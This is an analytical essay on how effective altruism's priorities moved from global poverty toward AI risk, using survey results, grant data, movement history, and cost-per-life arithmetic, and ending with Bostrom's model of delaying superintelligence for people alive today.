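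Since 2015 the survey has asked people to rate each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources at all to being the top priority. The wording of the options changed slightly after 2017, and the organisers have also changed the list of causes. The table uses figures from McCormick (2017) in *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences*, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, and Pedersen and Moss (2025) in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*:

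| Survey | Respondents | Poverty: top priority | AI: top priority | Poverty: top or near-top | AI: top or near-top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 1,470 | 41% | 16% | – | 45% |
| 2018 | 2,455 | – | – | 65% | 31–48% |
| 2019 | Over 1,900 | – | – | 62% | 44–49% |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | 30% | 35% | About 70% | About 70% |

(The reports for 2018 and 2019 give a range that covers most causes, not a separate figure for AI.)

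In 2022, *EA Survey* (Elsey and Moss) found poverty and AI roughly level as priorities among about 3,000 respondents. Fewer people now put poverty first, but most still want it near the top, so AI joined poverty as a leading cause and did not replace it.

Many members changed their minds about which cause to prioritise. A rise in the average doesn't prove this, because different people answer the survey each year. To follow the same people over time, Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?*, matched 184 people who took the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Thirty-six of them had raised AI to a top or near-top priority and seven had lowered it, a net gain of 29, while poverty had a net loss of eight. In 2019, 42% of respondents told Rethink Charity that they had changed cause since joining, and most of those had moved away from poverty.

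People who are more involved in the movement are more likely to favour work on AI risk. In 2024, highly engaged members wanted 38.9% of resources to go to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged members wanted 29.7% to go to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term ones.

Members may come to favour AI as they learn more, or those who disagree with the movement's direction may lose interest and leave. The measure of engagement may also be biased. One reader objected that it depends largely on working directly for the movement's causes, so someone who has an ordinary job and is a committed donor to poverty charities may look less engaged.

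### How the money moved

Grants are harder to compare over time. By one rough estimate, global health received $185 million in 2019 (44% of the movement's money), longtermist work $116 million (28%) and farm animal welfare $55 million (13%). About 600 members who answered a supplementary survey in late 2023 and early 2024 wanted global health to receive 29.7%, a smaller share than it received in 2019, with 23.2% going to AI and 16% to other existential risks.

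*Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation on the EA Forum, covers later years. One reader concluded that total grants had fallen since 2022 entirely because of a drop in global health funding, while other causes had held steady or grown. Another pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, which would add $155 million to the total and change many of the conclusions. The compiler then added a second analysis.

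These data have large gaps. An earlier edition's summary left out about 20% of Open Philanthropy's grants because they went to other causes, such as criminal justice reform. The compiler also had to assign each of Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas to a broad cause. Readers noticed that the 2025 edition lacked money from Longview and Founders Pledge, which advise donors. Grant totals also leave out any spending by AI companies on their own safety research.

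The result depends heavily on the funder. By Davis's count, Coefficient Giving granted over three times as much for long-term and existential risks in 2025 as for global health. But GiveWell gave $309 million that year just to programmes outside its list of top charities, about twice what Davis counted for global health at Coefficient Giving. Davis counted $840 million in total from Coefficient Giving, which says it directed over $1 billion. The figures support the claim that funding for AI has increased greatly since 2015, but they don't establish a precise share for each cause.

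### Evidence that the argument mattered

Some organisations said that their ranking of problems depended on how much weight they gave future generations. Around 2014, 80,000 Hours wrote that global catastrophic risks, including AI, would drop out of its top five for someone who gave those generations less weight. This is unusually good evidence because the same people ranked the same problems under both assumptions. However, it applies only to that organisation at that time. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons in 2016 were mostly about experts and technology.

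The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) presents the far future as the reason AI matters so much, and recent technical progress as the reason to start work now. It addresses people who want to improve the quality of the future, including those who mainly want to prevent suffering. As evidence of progress, it cites examples such as a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Atari games. It also cites a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

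The survey offers some evidence about members in general. In 2022, 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to prefer work on existential risks to work on poverty and mental health, with a correlation of 0.457. Squaring this gives 0.21, so the answers account for about a fifth of the variation in that preference, which is a lot for a single question.

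There are several reasons not to read too much into it:

- Being comfortable with projects that have a low chance of a large success predicted the same preference about equally well.
- Longtermist beliefs went with support for AI much more than with support for biosecurity or nuclear security, although the far-future argument applies to all three. A longtermist could answer that an AI catastrophe is more likely to be permanent.
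- Between 2022 and 2024, agreement with the statement about the long-term future fell slightly while AI's rating kept rising. The latest increase therefore can't be due to a spread of longtermism among respondents.
- The labels mix two motives. In 2019, 85% of people who gave AI top priority chose "Long Term Future/Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction" when they had to pick one broad cause. Someone who feared that AI would kill their own children would probably have picked it too.

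The same difficulty came up in the discussion of the 2024 results. A reader suggested that many members expect dangerous AI within ten years and so don't need future generations as a reason to worry. Moss replied that people who rate AI risk highly want almost twice as much money to go to longtermist causes. But the survey called that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so this doesn't settle the question. Moss thinks members disagree more about evidence and uncertainty than about how much they care about the future.

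Worry about AI could also lead people to longtermism, if they join groups where longtermism is common and adopt it afterwards.

### Other explanations

Bostrom published the far-future argument in 2003, and it had changed little by 2015, so it can't explain on its own why effective altruists turned to AI when they did. Progress in machine learning explains the timing much better, since the movement's main organisations changed their priorities soon after computers began to match people at recognising images and playing Go.

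But all large donors could read about those results, and very few started to fund AI safety. Effective altruists must have had another reason to respond so early. They were used to comparing causes by scale and neglectedness, and many already thought extinction would be uniquely bad. They also knew people who had worried about AI for years.

The most serious alternative to the philosophical explanation is that people already worried about AI brought that concern into effective altruism. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI more capable than people. It turned to the dangers in 2005, years before effective altruism had a name, after its staff realised that such an AI might harm or even exterminate humanity. By 2014 Less Wrong was one of the three most common places where survey respondents had first heard of effective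 altruism, so some members were probably worried about AI before they joined.

The later surveys fit this explanation. In 2019, after controlling for other differences, Less Wrong members were 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future as the most important broad cause, and people coached by 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely. But Rethink Charity's model explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices, and it couldn't show whether members learned their views on Less Wrong or went there because they already held them.

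The people who worried about AI early on also cared about the far future. Campos and Schiff trace their culture to transhumanism. In a 2014 argument with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky measured the stakes in galaxies. For him and Bostrom, concerns about AI and the far future developed together, and it may be impossible to say which came first.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a similar case. The book made AI risk respectable, and its reception helped to change Karnofsky's mind. But Bostrom ends it by saying that reducing existential risk is our main moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. Readers could take his warning about AI seriously without accepting this moral claim, although they met both ideas in the same book.

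Large donors certainly made the field bigger. A reader of the 2022 survey results cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of the money for building the movement, most of it for longtermist work, and found it unsurprising that a cause with so much funding had many supporters. Moss replied that extra money probably has less and less influence on members' opinions, and that the views of prominent people matter separately from funding.

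Money can't have created the original interest in AI, because 332 people supported work on it in the 2014 survey, two years before Open Philanthropy made it a priority. The size of a donor's fortune also doesn't explain the choice of AI over other causes. At Open Philanthropy, that choice depended on Karnofsky's judgement.

The far-future argument was probably an important cause of the turn to AI risk, but not a sufficient one. It gave effective altruists a reason to take unprecedented dangers seriously, and people on Less Wrong and at Oxford had already decided that AI was the worst of them. Technical progress then made the danger seem close, and a few donors paid for the work. This explanation fits the order of events, but nobody can observe how the movement would have developed without the astronomical waste argument. Researchers could get closer to an answer by surveying members on how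 they would rank AI if only people alive today counted.

### AI risk without future generations

Effective altruists might have prioritised AI risk even if they had counted only people alive today. Suppose AI has a 3% chance of killing all eight billion of them, and that $1 billion of well-chosen safety work would remove 0.5% of that risk. The work would save 8 billion × 0.03 × 0.005 = 1.2 million lives in expectation, at about $830 each. GiveWell's charities could save a life for about $4,300, according to the figures Alexander used in 2022.

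The 0.5% is a guess, so it is more useful to work out how much the money would have to achieve. At $4,300 per life, $1 billion spent on health charities saves about 233,000 people. To match this, safety work must lower the probability of extinction by about one in 34,000:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 0.03% |
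| 1% | 80 million | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 3% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 29% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% can reasonably expect $1 billion to do that much, while someone who puts it at 0.01% can't.

Counting years of life makes AI work look somewhat worse. Malaria mostly kills young children, who might otherwise live another 60 years, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. On those figures, the required shares rise by half. They rise further if the danger is decades away, because many people alive now will have died of other causes by then.

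Gregory Lewis estimated in 2018 that reducing existential risk would cost about $300,000 per life saved. That is roughly 70 times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life, so reducing existential risk would be a poor choice for a donor who could buy bed nets instead. But $300,000 is only 3% of the $10 million at which the US government values a life, so the same work would be an excellent choice for a rich country's government.

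Carl Shulman, who had once written about astronomical waste, has argued that governments would spend far more on preventing catastrophes if they just applied their ordinary cost-benefit rules. Alexander made the stronger claim that a donor could do more good by reducing existential risk than by giving to GiveWell's charities.

Alexander's claim is harder to defend than Shulman's because it requires safety work to be better than one of the cheapest known ways of saving lives. If $1 billion of safety work achieves a hundredth of what a donor hopes, a donor who isn't a longtermist may have chosen wrongly, but a longtermist could overestimate its effect by much more and still prefer it.

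These calculations show that concern for living people could have led effective altruists to AI, but not that it did, since Lewis, Shulman and Alexander were writing after the movement's main organisations had already chosen to prioritise AI. They do weaken the claim that an effective altruist who works on AI today must be a longtermist. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also describes the effective altruists in its sample as lukewarm about longtermism.

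### When living people would benefit from speed

Someone who counts only living people must also count the good that AI might do them, as Bostrom does in his 2026 paper on superintelligence. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, whereas many people compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

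His best-known result, that a risk of up to about 97% could be acceptable, assumes that people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would be 67% if life also became twice as good. The 97% figure is also hard to accept because average life expectancy would be the same if superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would agree to that.

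If superintelligence is delayed, some living people will die before they can benefit from it. In his main model, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year until it arrives. If launching it now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the risk falls to about 18%, because 2.5% of those who might have benefited will have died. That death rate is probably too high for a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population each year, so a fall in risk from 20% to 19.4% would be enough to justify waiting a year. On the total view, even that small reduction would justify waiting for millions of years.

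In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. They could also keep testing it and use the results to decide when to launch. He warns that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good.

The best delay depends on the assumptions. A longer wait suits people who dislike risking their remaining years. If medicine were about to slow ageing by 90%, waiting 50 years might make sense, because most people alive now would live to benefit. But people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

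Bostrom does not offer this as a complete answer, since it leaves out future generations. Some readers objected that living people care about more than their own lifespan. They may want their children to be happy, or not want the world to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and that concern for children favours a longer wait, while concern for elderly parents favours a shorter one.

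People's attitudes to delay may therefore be better evidence of their motives than how highly they rate AI risk, since concern for the living and concern for the far future can both support safety research. Someone might put the risk at 10% and be willing to wait a century to remove it. Unless medicine improves greatly, nearly everyone alive today would die before superintelligence arrived. A person who still prefers to wait must be giving weight to future generations, valuing humanity's survival for its own sake, or doubting that superintelligence would do much for the living.
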